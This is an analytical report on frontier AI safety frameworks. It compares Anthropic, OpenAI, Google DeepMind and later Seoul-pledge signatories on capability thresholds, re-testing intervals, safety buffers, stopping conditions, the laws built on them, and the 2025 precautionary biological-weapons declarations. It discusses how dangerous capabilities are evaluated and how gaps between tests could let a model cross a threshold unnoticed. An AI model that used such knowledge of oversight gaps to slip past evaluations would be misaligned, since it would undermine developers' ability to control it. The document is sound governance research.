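| When release stops | A level 3 model stays back until expert testers fail to get catastrophically useful help from it | Any area remains high or critical after safeguards | A model has a critical capability but lacks suitable deployment safeguards |
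| When development stops | Security measures for the next level are not ready | Any area remains critical after safeguards | Security safeguards are not ready, though the company may add "additional protocols" instead of stopping |
| Repeat tests | Every 4x in effective compute and every three months | Whenever effective compute grows more than 2x, or after a major algorithmic breakthrough | Aim of every 6x in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning |
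| Oversight | A Responsible Scaling Officer reports to the board each quarter | An internal group advises, the company's leadership decides and the board can overrule it | Outside involvement still under exploration |
| Credit given | Christiano, ARC Evals and government proposals | ARC Evals' post, through a link | The British government, METR, Anthropic and OpenAI |

All three companies adopted the first four parts of METR's outline in some form. Google DeepMind offered the least on accountability, writing only that it was exploring when to alert outside bodies and how to involve independent experts.

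The companies differed more in how they filled in the outline. Only OpenAI included persuasion, and Google DeepMind's first version covered biological threats but not chemical, radiological or nuclear ones. Neither rival adopted Anthropic's safety levels, the most recognisable feature of its policy. *On DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework* treats Anthropic's levels, OpenAI's grades and Google DeepMind's critical capabilities as counterparts, but describes a "substantial philosophical contrast" between Anthropic, which assigned one level to the whole model, and the other two companies, which looked at individual capabilities.

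The wording on stopping also became softer. Anthropic committed to pausing training whenever its safety measures fell behind. OpenAI ruled out further development of a model still rated critical after safeguards, except for work that made it safer. Google DeepMind wrote that it would pause deployment or development "or implement additional protocols", such as more precise warning tests. A developer copying Anthropic's text would have had to weaken this passage deliberately.

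### The re-testing interval as a test of copying

Each company promised to repeat its tests as its models grew, and each measured growth in effective compute. No experiment had established how much growth should prompt a new test, so every company had to pick a number. If two companies picked the same arbitrary number, that is evidence that one copied the other.

Suppose that a developer last tested a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP and is now training one with 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, using better algorithms that make each operation one and a half times as productive. Effective compute will reach twelve times the old level by the end of the run (8 × 1.5). OpenAI's rule would require tests at about two, four and eight times the old level, after roughly 1.3, 2.7 and 5.3 × 10²⁵ operations. Anthropic's rule would require one test during the run, at four times the old level. Google DeepMind's would also require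 one, at six times the old level, after 4 × 10²⁵ operations.

A dangerous ability may emerge between two tests, so Anthropic added what it called a "safety buffer". Its tests should give a warning while the model is still a sixfold increase in effective compute away from becoming dangerous. If danger begins at 60 units of effective compute, the warning should come at 10. In the worst case, the developer tests the model just below 10, gets no warning, and tests again just below 40. The second test gives the warning, and effective compute can still grow by half before it reaches 60, so the testers have time to work while training continues.

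With the same buffer and a sixfold interval, the second test would come just below 60, leaving no such time. With a twofold interval, it would come just below 20, leaving room for threefold growth. Google DeepMind also promised a "safety buffer", but its passage on intervals doesn't state the buffer's size. *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious* interprets the framework as requiring a buffer of at least 6x, the minimum that would prevent a model from crossing a threshold between tests.

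The measurements behind this arithmetic are less exact than it implies. Anthropic estimated effective compute by tracking how a model's capabilities grew, for example through its prediction error on a set of test data. Google DeepMind's definition combined model size, the amount of training data, computing power and algorithmic progress. It estimated that a sixfold increase corresponded to a model about 2 to 2.5 times as large. This is consistent with enlarging the model and its training data in equal proportion, since the square root of six is about 2.4. But a dangerous skill may improve less smoothly than effective compute, in which case nobody can be sure that a warning set at 10 units leaves a sixfold safety margin.

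The time limit between tests could matter more than the growth in compute that also triggers them. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, as in the earlier illustration of Anthropic's AI research threshold, it doubles in about 3.8 months, quadruples in 7.6 and grows sixfold in 9.8. Outside a large training run, tests at Anthropic and Google DeepMind would therefore usually fall due under the three-month rule first. OpenAI set no fixed interval and promised to test "as often as needed".

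The different multiples are evidence that nobody copied the interval itself. Yet all three numbers appear in Anthropic's policy: 4x as the interval, 6x as the buffer, and 2x as an interval it might use at higher safety levels. This could easily be chance with such small round numbers, and little else links OpenAI's framework to Anthropic's. Google DeepMind's framework shares more with it. Both companies tested every three months and used the term "safety buffer" and the number six, and Google DeepMind cited Anthropic's policy. Any one of these could be a coincidence; three months, for example, is a business quarter. Together they suggest that Google DeepMind's staff consulted Anthropic's mechanism and chose a longer interval. METR's sample wording is another possible source, so even here direct borrowing from Anthropic is likely but unproven.

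Anthropic was the first to revise the rule. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), which took effect that October, kept the 4x multiple but doubled the calendar interval from three months to six. It also divided the testing into two stages. Anthropic would "routinely" do a preliminary check, and run the full set of tests if effective compute had grown fourfold or six months of improvements had accumulated since the last full set. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* criticises this as weaker than the original, because "routinely" has no deadline. A company could do its preliminary check late and so miss the six-month mark without breaking the rule.

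A month later, an updated edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* still compared only these three frameworks, and quoted Anthropic's 4x, OpenAI's 2x and Google DeepMind's 6x. OpenAI had kept its number for eleven months and Google DeepMind for six, with no sign of agreement on a common figure. Anthropic's change had removed the three-month interval it shared with Google DeepMind, so the two frameworks had become less alike on this detail. A month is too short to tell whether Google DeepMind would have followed. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both issued new versions of their frameworks in 2025, and Anthropic rebuilt its policy around risk reports in February 2026.

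The names of two documents are a better candidate for copying. Anthropic's October 2024 policy calls for a Capability Report, on whether a model has reached a threshold, and a Safeguards Report, on whether the protections are good enough. Six months later, OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* renamed the company's Preparedness Scorecard "Capabilities Reports" and introduced "Safeguards Reports". The two companies might have thought of such plain names independently, but OpenAI already had a name for the first document, and no change in the risk had made it unsuitable. If OpenAI did borrow the terms, it copied a way of organising the evidence rather than a judgement about what is dangerous.

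### Anthropic's "Race to the Top"

Anthropic hoped from the start that other companies would imitate its policy. In its 2023 announcement, it said it wanted the policy to provide "useful inspiration" to them, and in the 2024 revision it listed being "exportable" among the qualities that risk governance should have. OpenAI also encouraged others in the industry to adopt similar approaches.

Amodei calls the general strategy a "Race to the Top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes three ways a careful company can change the rest of the industry. Other companies can adopt the safety techniques it publishes, and they can match the practices that attract good staff to it. Its detailed published analyses of risk can also help the public oversee every company.

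These routes involve different kinds of influence. A company that adopts a published technique because it appears to work is using another company's information. Publishing risk analyses could lead to outside pressure on all developers, whether or not they pay attention to one another. Amodei's main evidence is his story about recruits, which supports the second route, imitation driven by rivalry. He reports similar effects among customers and the media, and compares the process to Adam Smith's invisible hand.

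The evidence is Amodei's own account, and he is an interested party. He does not name a practice, a company that adopted it or a date, so outsiders cannot check the account against what rivals did. Evidence from the rivals themselves would be more convincing, such as a recruiter's memo followed by a change in policy. The account is also no reason to think that recruits led companies to adopt the frameworks of 2023 and 2024. If they did, their influence might be strongest on what a candidate can see from outside, such as whether a company has a framework at all, and weaker on how thoroughly it tests its models.

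Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that the dynamic is real and usually has good effects, though he worries about candidates' sincerity. His larger objection is that Anthropic encourages others to hurry towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) by building ever more capable models, even as its example encourages them to be careful. He thinks this is a bad trade-off because he considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate".

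Amodei concedes part of this. He writes that a leading company can pull others upward with more force, but that being ahead also accelerates the field, and adds in a footnote that the approach still works to some extent for a company that is not in the lead. To thezvi, that last concession removes much of the reason for being at the front. They therefore disagree about how much extra influence the lead brings and how much it speeds up everyone else, and neither man measures either effect. Amodei responds by pointing to Anthropic's record, which he says includes giving up revenue and parts of its commercial lead for its mission. In thezvi's view the record is mixed, with some decisions that hurt the company in the short term and others where it did not do the right thing.

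### What best explains the likeness

Of the four explanations for the shared outline, a common source has the strongest support. The evidence is strong for Anthropic, which documented METR's part in its own policy. It is good for OpenAI, which linked to METR's post, had worked with the same team on testing GPT-4 and produced a document with a similar structure, although it did not say that METR had advised it. The evidence is weaker for Google DeepMind, which cited METR as one source among several.

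METR's role also makes imitation between the companies harder to detect. A developer that took its outline from Anthropic's policy would have been using METR's ideas indirectly, and its framework might look the same as if it had taken them from METR. Only features that Anthropic added can distinguish the two routes. Its rivals did not adopt the most distinctive of these, the safety levels, but Google DeepMind probably borrowed parts of the testing mechanism. If so, it copied particular clauses on top of a common outline, and the documents don't show whether it did this out of respect for Anthropic's judgement or to keep up with Anthropic.

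Government pressure explains the timing of the frameworks better than their content. METR noted in September 2023 that the British technology secretary and a Californian state senator were already discussing responsible scaling. OpenAI presented its new team to one international summit, and Google DeepMind released its framework days before the next, in Seoul. The forum post *DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework* suggested on the day of release that the company may have rushed it out for the summit. No law yet required any of the three frameworks, but companies due to appear before ministers had a reason to have one ready.

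Governments may also have influenced some of the content. Anthropic and OpenAI both referred to voluntary commitments they had made to the White House in July 2023, and METR pointed out that companies had promised in those commitments to test for self-replication. This is one reason autonomy might appear in every framework even if no company had copied it from another.

Similar circumstances probably account for some of the remaining likeness. The companies were training comparable models and consulting the same research on biology and computer security, so they were likely to worry about the same dangers. These similarities do not explain why all three chose to write down conditional thresholds for the first time within eight months.

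The agreement among the three companies is therefore weaker evidence that the outline is sound than it looks. With the invented percentages used earlier, agreement among three companies that had each studied the idea separately would multiply the odds that it was sound by about 3.4 (1.5³). If all three relied on METR's reasoning, their agreement would multiply the odds by close to 1.5. The companies did more of their own thinking about the intervals, the risk areas and the conditions for stopping, and they disagreed on those parts.

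## From three frameworks to twelve: the Seoul pledge and the laws that followed

On 21 May 2024, four days after Google DeepMind released its framework, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit. The agreement required any signatory without a safety framework to publish one. Four more companies joined in February 2025, and by March twelve of the twenty had a framework.

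### What the companies promised in Seoul

The first signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Samsung, xAI, Zhipu (a Chinese start-up), Mistral AI (a French start-up), Naver (South Korea's largest search company), and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute (both from Abu Dhabi). Their deadline was the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025.

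AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies, reproduces the pledge in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company agreed to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable without mitigation, explain how it chose them, and give examples of situations that would cross them. It would also describe its safeguards and what it would do if a model reached a threshold. "In the extreme", if no safeguard could keep the risk below the threshold, it would not develop or deploy the model. Each company would assign internal responsibility for these commitments and explain how outsiders helped check them.

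Each part of METR's 2023 outline (limits, protections, evaluation, response and accountability) has a counterpart in the Seoul pledge. A company that followed the pledge could therefore end up with METR's structure even if nobody there had read METR's post or a rival's framework. The pledge probably came out of negotiations with AI companies in the weeks before the summit, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI rules by a Washington think tank. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the first three companies to adopt frameworks, had done so by then, so they may have helped write the standard that the rest had to meet.

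The pledge was voluntary and carried no penalty. It left each company to decide which dangers to cover and where to set the thresholds.

### Who published, and who did not

Several companies published close to the deadline. Longterm Wiki's *METR's Analysis of Frontier AI Safety Cases (FAISC)*, which includes a copy of METR's index, dates Meta's framework to 3 February 2025 and Microsoft's to 8 February, two days before the week of the Paris summit. Google DeepMind issued the second version of its framework the same month, and xAI published a draft. On 7 February, MLex (2025) reported that four more companies had signed the pledge: the AI chipmaker NVIDIA, the American start-up Magic, and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.AI.

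The March 2025 edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted all twelve frameworks, so none of the nine new ones was more than seven weeks late. The exception is xAI if its draft doesn't count, because its final version came out in August. Common pressure would produce this clustering around a deadline, but the timing is little help in working out where the companies got their content.

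The other eight signatories had no framework for severe risks in December 2025, ten months after the deadline. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu as having published nothing. IBM had summarised its existing AI governance, and Samsung had published a safety framework for AI that runs on devices such as phones.

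There is little evidence that lack of money explains some of these gaps. Mistral had less revenue and fewer users than its American rivals (The Star, *Mistral developing new AI model for banks lacking Mythos access*, 2026), but it was still building new models fifteen months after the deadline. Inflection is more likely to have left the frontier, since Microsoft had hired most of its staff two months before Inflection signed. But Cohere and Magic are also small, and both published a framework.

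Location predicts which signatories published a framework better than size does. Nine of the eleven American signatories published one, all except IBM and Inflection. Only three of the nine from other countries did (Cohere, G42 and Naver), and none of the three Chinese companies did. American developers recruit from the same pool, and most had already made similar promises to the White House in 2023, so people may have expected more of them. With only twenty companies, though, it is hard to separate the effect of location from other differences, such as how capable their models are.

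### What the twelve frameworks contain

METR's December 2025 edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* checks the twelve frameworks for nine elements.

| Element | Frameworks that include it | Companies that leave it out |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployed models | 12 | None |
| Accountability | 12 | None |
| Policy on updates | 12 | None |
| Security for model weights | 11 | Naver |
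| Capability thresholds | 9 | Cohere, Naver, NVIDIA |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Cohere, Magic, NVIDIA |
| Timing of evaluations | 9 | Cohere, NVIDIA, xAI |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |
| Tests that draw out a model's full capability | 7 | Cohere, Magic, Naver, NVIDIA, xAI |

In every framework, the developer commits to using safeguards, overseeing them and revising the document. These are also the elements that a company can satisfy with the least specific promises. Fewer frameworks set conditions for stopping, though every signatory had accepted in Seoul that it might have to stop. According to METR, Cohere, Naver and NVIDIA had published frameworks without the capability thresholds that most others use, but the pledge also allowed companies to define thresholds in other ways, such as by estimating risk.

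Cohere's framework differs most from the others. The company sells models to businesses, and the risks it covers include malware, child sexual exploitation, illegal discrimination and insecure code. It leaves out radiological and nuclear weapons and self-replicating models, arguing that studies of these dangers often lacked well-developed methods or clear theories of how harm would happen. NVIDIA's framework also includes unlawful discrimination, and the company sorts models by their capabilities, their intended use and how autonomously they act. Naver's framework covers misuse and loss of control, but METR found nothing in it on protecting model weights.

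Unlike most of the other developers, xAI and Magic rely heavily on benchmark scores to assess their models. Outsiders can check a score more easily than a phrase like "meaningful assistance", but a score is useful only to the extent that the benchmark reflects the real danger. A score can also become inconvenient, as happened at xAI.

### How much each company commits to

METR recorded only whether an element was present. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study for the non-profit SaferAI, graded how much companies had promised. It used 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. The criteria covered how a company identifies risks, analyses them, treats them and governs the whole process, with equal weight for each of these four areas.

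Each company received one of seven scores, from 0 to 100%, on each criterion. A company got 0% if its framework did not mention the matter, 50% for a structured approach with important gaps, and 100% for an exemplary one. Wording such as "we may consider" scored lower than "we will". Two researchers did the initial scoring, and two others checked all 780 scores for consistency.

| Company | Score | Company | Score |
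|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | Amazon | 18% |
| OpenAI | 33% | xAI | 16% |
| G42 | 24% | NVIDIA | 16% |
| Meta | 21% | Magic | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | Naver | 10% |
| Microsoft | 18% | Cohere | 8% |

Only the six companies in the left half of the table have frameworks that contain all nine of METR's elements. Their scores range from 18% to 34%, so frameworks with the same elements can differ a great deal in how firmly they bind the company.

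The low scores partly reflect the choice of benchmark. Nuclear power and aviation have had decades to develop their practices, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their standard is an aspiration. Their "peer ceiling" is a better guide to imitation. It is the score an imaginary company would get if it adopted the best existing provision on every criterion. For example, if one company scored 90% and 10% on two equally weighted criteria and another scored 10% and 70%, their averages would be 50% and 40%, but the peer ceiling would be 80%. For the real frameworks, the peer ceiling is 54%, three times the median score of 18%.

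If companies routinely copied the strongest parts of one another's frameworks, the median would be much closer to the ceiling. The gap is widest in governance, where the ceiling is 75% and the median 20%, even though governance is the easiest area to copy. Banks have long had risk officers and risk committees, and creating these roles requires no new scientific research. Anthropic has described its Responsible Scaling Officer in public since 2023, but no other company scored above 25% for having an executive risk officer. Only G42 described a formal risk committee of managers. OpenAI scored 90% for its Safety Advisory Group, and the next best companies on that criterion scored 25%.

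The gap was smallest in risk analysis, with a ceiling of 39% and a median of 17%. Developers may have little worth copying in this area because nobody has good methods yet. Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept in terms an outsider could verify. Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Frameworks and Standards*, reached a compatible conclusion by comparing the frameworks with international risk management standards. The frameworks have concrete mechanisms, such as thresholds and triggers for new tests, but they often leave out what counts as a risk, why a threshold is where it is, and how a test result translates into likelihood and severity of harm. The standards cover these matters more systematically, but they are abstract, slow to change, and were not written with frontier AI in mind. The two studies are not fully independent, because Siméon Campos,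 SaferAI's founder, is an author of both.

SaferAI's ranking may also be biased. The criteria derive from a risk-management framework that Campos and others proposed, and SaferAI helped write the G42 document that came third. Stelling and colleagues disclose this, and they publish the reasons for every score so that readers can check them. Rankings also depend on what the graders count. SaferAI ranked Meta slightly above Google DeepMind, but AI Lab Watch, which looked at a broader range of safety practices, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

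Two companies revised their frameworks during the study, and both weakened some of their promises. In February 2025, xAI committed to letting outside testers examine its safeguards and to notifying law enforcement immediately in an emergency. By August, it had dropped the commitment to outside testing of safeguards, written that it "may" notify law enforcement, and removed specific capability thresholds from the draft. In July, it had released Grok 4, whose results on computer-security tests exceeded those thresholds. METR still counts xAI among the nine companies with thresholds because the final document sets out quantitative measures that the company "may utilize".

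Google DeepMind made similar changes in the third version of its framework, in September 2025. It replaced the three councils named in the second version as responsible for oversight with an "appropriate governance function". The second version also said that the company would update its safety arguments through further testing, but the third says only that it may do so if necessary. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for such changes, although the Seoul signatories had promised to explain publicly how their approaches changed. A company can have good reasons for changes like these, and its internal practice may stay the same or even improve.

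### Did the later companies use a template?

Later adopters in the hospital study tended to take the standard form, but the later AI frameworks vary in how much of it they include. Of the nine later frameworks, Meta's, G42's and Microsoft's contain all nine elements on METR's list, Amazon's has eight, Magic's seven, xAI's six, Naver's and NVIDIA's five each, and Cohere's four. The three earliest frameworks also contain all nine, though METR originally drew up the list by studying them. In SaferAI's study, the later companies averaged 16% and the earliest three 29%.

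Cohere adapted its framework to its own business, as early adopters typically did in the hospital study. Most of the other differences are omissions. The companies responsible may have wanted a framework more than they wanted to be bound by one, but developers with less capable models also have less reason to write detailed rules about catastrophe.

The comparison with hospitals may also be premature. The nine later companies published within ten months of the Seoul pledge, when they had three quite different models to choose from. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a fuller template than METR's sample wording of 2023, came out only afterwards. It is written as if by an imaginary developer, with sample wording and blanks to fill in, and anyone may reuse it without asking. A company writing its first framework today can adopt the standard form much more easily than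 Meta or Naver could.

Specific details are better evidence of borrowing. According to Stelling and colleagues, Naver promised to evaluate its systems every three months or whenever performance increased sixfold. Google DeepMind's first framework used the same two numbers, but applied the second to effective compute. A sixfold increase in performance is an odd thing to measure, because performance has no natural unit. Someone at Naver probably worked from Google DeepMind's rule, or a text derived from it, and replaced effective compute with performance.

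If so, Naver did not copy its source's later change. By the time of SaferAI's study, Anthropic was the only company whose framework tied testing to both a fixed interval and growth in compute, so Google DeepMind had apparently dropped at least one of its two original triggers. Naver's failure to follow may reflect neglect more than independent judgement. METR lists revised versions for only four of the twelve frameworks (Anthropic's, OpenAI's, Google DeepMind's and xAI's), although all twelve companies had said how they would keep theirs up to date.

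Anthropic's threshold for AI research also uses the same factor of two as an earlier Google DeepMind example. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework gave a doubling of the 2020 to 2024 rate of progress as an example of dangerous acceleration. A year later, Anthropic's policy set its threshold at double the 2018 to 2024 rate. The periods end in the same year, which makes the match closer and suggests that the companies shared a source or that one had read the other's work, though it doesn't show which explanation is right. Google DeepMind replaced its figure with "historical rates" in September 2025, and Anthropic still had its own five months later.

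Other resemblances are weaker. Amazon's "Critical Capability Thresholds" sound like Google DeepMind's "Critical Capability Levels". Microsoft grades risks as low, medium, high or critical, as OpenAI did in 2023, but security engineers commonly use the same four words to rate software flaws.

The later companies also had help from advisers. Campos (2025), in *The EU Code of Practice*, says SaferAI co-wrote G42's framework. In *Published company policies*, METR offers sample frameworks and invites developers to contact it for support. G42 therefore resembles the leading developers at least partly because it had a specialist adviser, and its high score does not mean it copied any of them.

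### Promises and practice

An older set of promises offers some evidence on whether companies keep their promises. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, examined sixteen companies that had signed eight commitments. Fifteen signed in 2023 and Apple signed in 2024. The researchers divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme for detecting insider threats. For each question, a company earned a point if its own public documents showed by the end of 2024 that it had done what it promised.

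The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety work, had the six highest scores. Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero.

This looks like decoupling, especially alongside METR's finding that eleven of the twelve later documents include security for model weights. Cohere, Meta and NVIDIA scored zero in the White House study, yet their frameworks have a security section. But Wang and colleagues measured disclosure, and the companies had not promised to publish details of their security. A company might keep its defences secret to avoid helping thieves. Some signatories, such as Salesforce and Palantir, do not mainly build large models. The data also predate Meta's framework, though it added little, since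 Stelling and colleagues gave its security measures only 10%.

The White House figures are better read as a measure of how little outsiders can verify. Individual cases provide firmer evidence when outsiders can see whether a company kept its commitments. xAI had committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results, but it released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers normally report them. In at least this case, the policy clearly did not govern practice.

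### What the laws took from the frameworks

Between 2025 and 2026, lawmakers turned much of the frameworks' outline into legal duties. The European Union's AI Act has covered new general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, with enforcement due to start a year later. Developers can comply by following the Code of Practice or by another route, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Companies that sign the Code's safety chapter must give the EU's AI Office a framework with measurable risk levels, including at least one that the model has not reached.

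California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to write, publish and follow a framework. The framework must describe, among other things, how they assess thresholds and protect unreleased model weights. A company that breaks its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, though it is not yet clear what would count as a violation. Like SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 require developers to assess and reduce risks and to publish their safety plan, sometimes in redacted form, but the three laws differ in other ways.

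| | EU Code of Practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | A voluntary way to comply with the AI Act | Signed September 2025 | Signed December 2025 | Approved by mid-2026 |
| Outside evaluation | Required, with exceptions | Optional, but developers must disclose whether they used it | Same as California | Required |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
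| Deadline for reporting incidents | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | Same as California |

CSIS argues that the American bills that became law were the ones that matched what companies already did. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely and would have placed duties on companies that supplied computing power. The governor vetoed it in September 2024. SB 53 and the RAISE Act were much less demanding, and legislators removed mandatory outside evaluation from both before they passed.

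Developers and governments therefore influenced each other. Developers wrote frameworks, governments turned the outline into a pledge and then into law, and the laws now oblige developers to keep their frameworks. CSIS describes the various rules as evolving together, through the same experts, campaign groups and companies, and doubts that Europe simply exported its own. Rishi Bommasani, for example, co-wrote the White House study, helped lead a working group on the EU Code and co-wrote a report that the Californian governor commissioned after the veto. According to CSIS, *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found a great deal of alignment between industry practice and the Code. One would expect this if the Code started from industry practice.

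Illinois is an exception to the pattern CSIS describes. The state requires outside evaluation, though only two of the twelve companies, Anthropic and G42, had firmly committed to regular outside reviews of whether they were following their frameworks. A handful of bills is also a small sample from which to conclude that only rules close to industry practice can pass.

The laws contain clearer evidence of copying than most of the frameworks do. Early American bills defined a catastrophe as at least 100 deaths or a large amount of damage. California lowered the number of deaths to 50 in the final text of SB 53, and New York and Illinois then used 50 too, as did a Massachusetts bill. New York also replaced its own test of which developers the law should cover with California's. No calculation showed that 50 was the right number, and CSIS notes that some state lawmakers coordinated their efforts.

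These laws make it harder to detect copying between developers. Suppose, using invented percentages, that without a law, a company that copies its rivals has a 60% chance of adding a particular clause to its framework, and a company that doesn't has a 30% chance. Seeing the clause then doubles the odds that the company copies. Once a law requires the clause, nearly every company will include it, so its presence is almost no evidence of copying. If Cohere or NVIDIA adds capability thresholds to its next framework, researchers would first need to check whether a law required them.

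Some similarities between frameworks can still be evidence of imitation despite these laws. California requires a developer to describe its thresholds but does not set their level, so a shared number or unusual phrase can point to a source if it does not come from the statute or METR's template. Companies below California's revenue limit of $500 million are free to leave out what larger ones must include. The frameworks of early 2025 also predate all of these legal duties, although their writers could have anticipated some of them.

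Legal duties may also change how companies write their frameworks. A company that can be fined for breaking its own promises has a reason to promise less, or to write "may" instead of "will". The new versions from xAI and Google DeepMind appeared in August and September 2025, just as the EU's rules began to apply and California was finishing its law. The timing is consistent with this, but there is no direct evidence that either company softened its wording because of the laws. If they did, common legal pressure made the two frameworks more alike in their vagueness, without either company copying the other.

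Some developers now separate their legal obligations from their voluntary commitments. Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI has a separate document for the same purpose. The compliance documents are likely to look alike because the same laws prescribe their contents. The voluntary policies are more useful for studying imitation because each company still decides what to include and when to remove it.

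## Biological-weapons thresholds and the precautionary declarations of 2025

Most frameworks with capability thresholds include one for biological weapons. Within about ten weeks in 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had to apply theirs to a new model. None could say whether its model had reached the threshold, but all three added safeguards anyway. They may have made similar decisions because their models had become similarly capable, or because one company's caution encouraged the next.

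### Six thresholds compared

The table compares six developers' thresholds, in the wording that *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* quoted in December 2025. Where a developer has several levels, the table shows the one closest to the other developers' thresholds. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.

| | Whom the model helps | How much | Kind of weapon | Baseline |
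|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (CBRN-3) | People with "basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree | "Significantly" helps them make or obtain a weapon and deploy it | CBRN | None stated |
| OpenAI (High) | "Novice" actors, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create the threat | Known biological or chemical threats | Unlimited access to the tools of 2021 |
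| Google DeepMind (CBRN uplift level 1) | "Low to medium resourced actors" | Enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale" in reference scenarios | CBRN | No generative AI |
| Microsoft (High) | A medium-skilled person, for example with a science education, or an expert with PhD-level education | "Meaningful uplift" in developing and delivering the threat | Known CBRN threats for the medium-skilled person, novel ones for the expert | None stated |
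| Meta (Outcome 1) | Small groups of low or moderate skill | Enough to succeed at complex laboratory work | Known chemical and biological weapons of medium impact | Implied, since the model must "uniquely enable" the threat |
| Amazon (Critical Capability Threshold) | A "non-subject matter expert" | "Material uplift" that lets them "reliably produce and deploy" a weapon | CBRN | Other publicly available research or tools |

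Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft describe much the same person, someone with basic technical training but no specialist knowledge. Amazon's non-expert and Meta's groups of moderate skill are similar. Google DeepMind classifies people by their resources instead, so its wording could cover a specialist with little money and leave out a rich amateur.

Because of small differences in the rest of the wording, the same model could cross one threshold and not another. A model that helped a mechanical engineer might cross Anthropic's threshold but not OpenAI's, which requires the person to have a relevant background. A model that helped people create a biological threat but not release it could cross OpenAI's threshold but not Anthropic's or Amazon's, which both include deployment. Help with a radiological weapon would count under four of the companies' thresholds, but not under OpenAI's or Meta's.

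The baseline can matter even more. Suppose, using invented figures, that a novice has a 2% chance of completing a dangerous task with the tools of 2021, a 5% chance with everything now available to the public, and a 6% chance with a new model. The model triples the novice's chances relative to OpenAI's baseline but raises them by only a fifth relative to Amazon's. Amazon's baseline also rises as public tools improve, whereas OpenAI's stays fixed.

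OpenAI's choice of 2021 is an arbitrary detail that could reveal copying, but none of the other five thresholds uses it. Anthropic and OpenAI both use the phrase "basic technical background", though OpenAI adds a word, but the phrase is too ordinary to be good evidence that either borrowed from the other.

### May to August 2025

Anthropic was the first of the three to act, releasing Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of safeguards than it had applied to any earlier model. *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* (Crouse, 2025) dates the announcement to 22 May. Anthropic wrote in *Activating ASL3 Protections* that it had "not yet determined" whether the model needed these safeguards. Its policy required the higher standard unless the company could establish that a model was far enough below the threshold.

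The evidence in Anthropic's *System card* (2025) came from uplift trials, sessions in which experts probed the model, and tests of its biological knowledge. Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 gave the level of help described in the threshold. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, report that participants' protocols in one trial scored 1.82 times as high with the model's help, but they warn that such trials were small and that the figures lacked confidence intervals. Anthropic kept the weaker Claude Sonnet 4, released alongside Opus 4, at the previous level.

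Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company began preparing the safeguards before any model needed them. These safeguards included classifiers that blocked dangerous exchanges, more than 100 security controls, and limits on how fast data could leave the systems holding the model's weights. Anthropic might remove or adjust them if it later found that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

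Eight weeks later, on 17 July, OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, which browses the web and carries out tasks on a computer. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) treats the agent as High in biology and chemistry, although the company lacked "definitive evidence" that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. This was the first time OpenAI had treated a model this way, according to Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent*. OpenAI reasoned that its previous models had been "on the cusp" of the threshold, and that several small improvements could together push a model over it.

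The test results were mixed. The agent did no better than earlier models on virology troubleshooting. It was the best of OpenAI's models at finding errors in laboratory protocols, but it scored below the median expert. SecureBio, an organisation that tests models' biological abilities, gave the agent ten very hard questions that required searching the scientific literature. The agent answered four correctly, compared with an average of 1.5 for o3, an earlier OpenAI model. But SecureBio had deliberately chosen questions that o3 usually got wrong, so the gap would probably be smaller on a random selection.

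Seven outside experts also spent three to five hours each with a version of the agent that did not refuse requests. They thought it would mainly benefit people who already had laboratory experience. An inexperienced user would still need practical skills, and some of the agent's mistakes could set even a semi-experienced person back by months.

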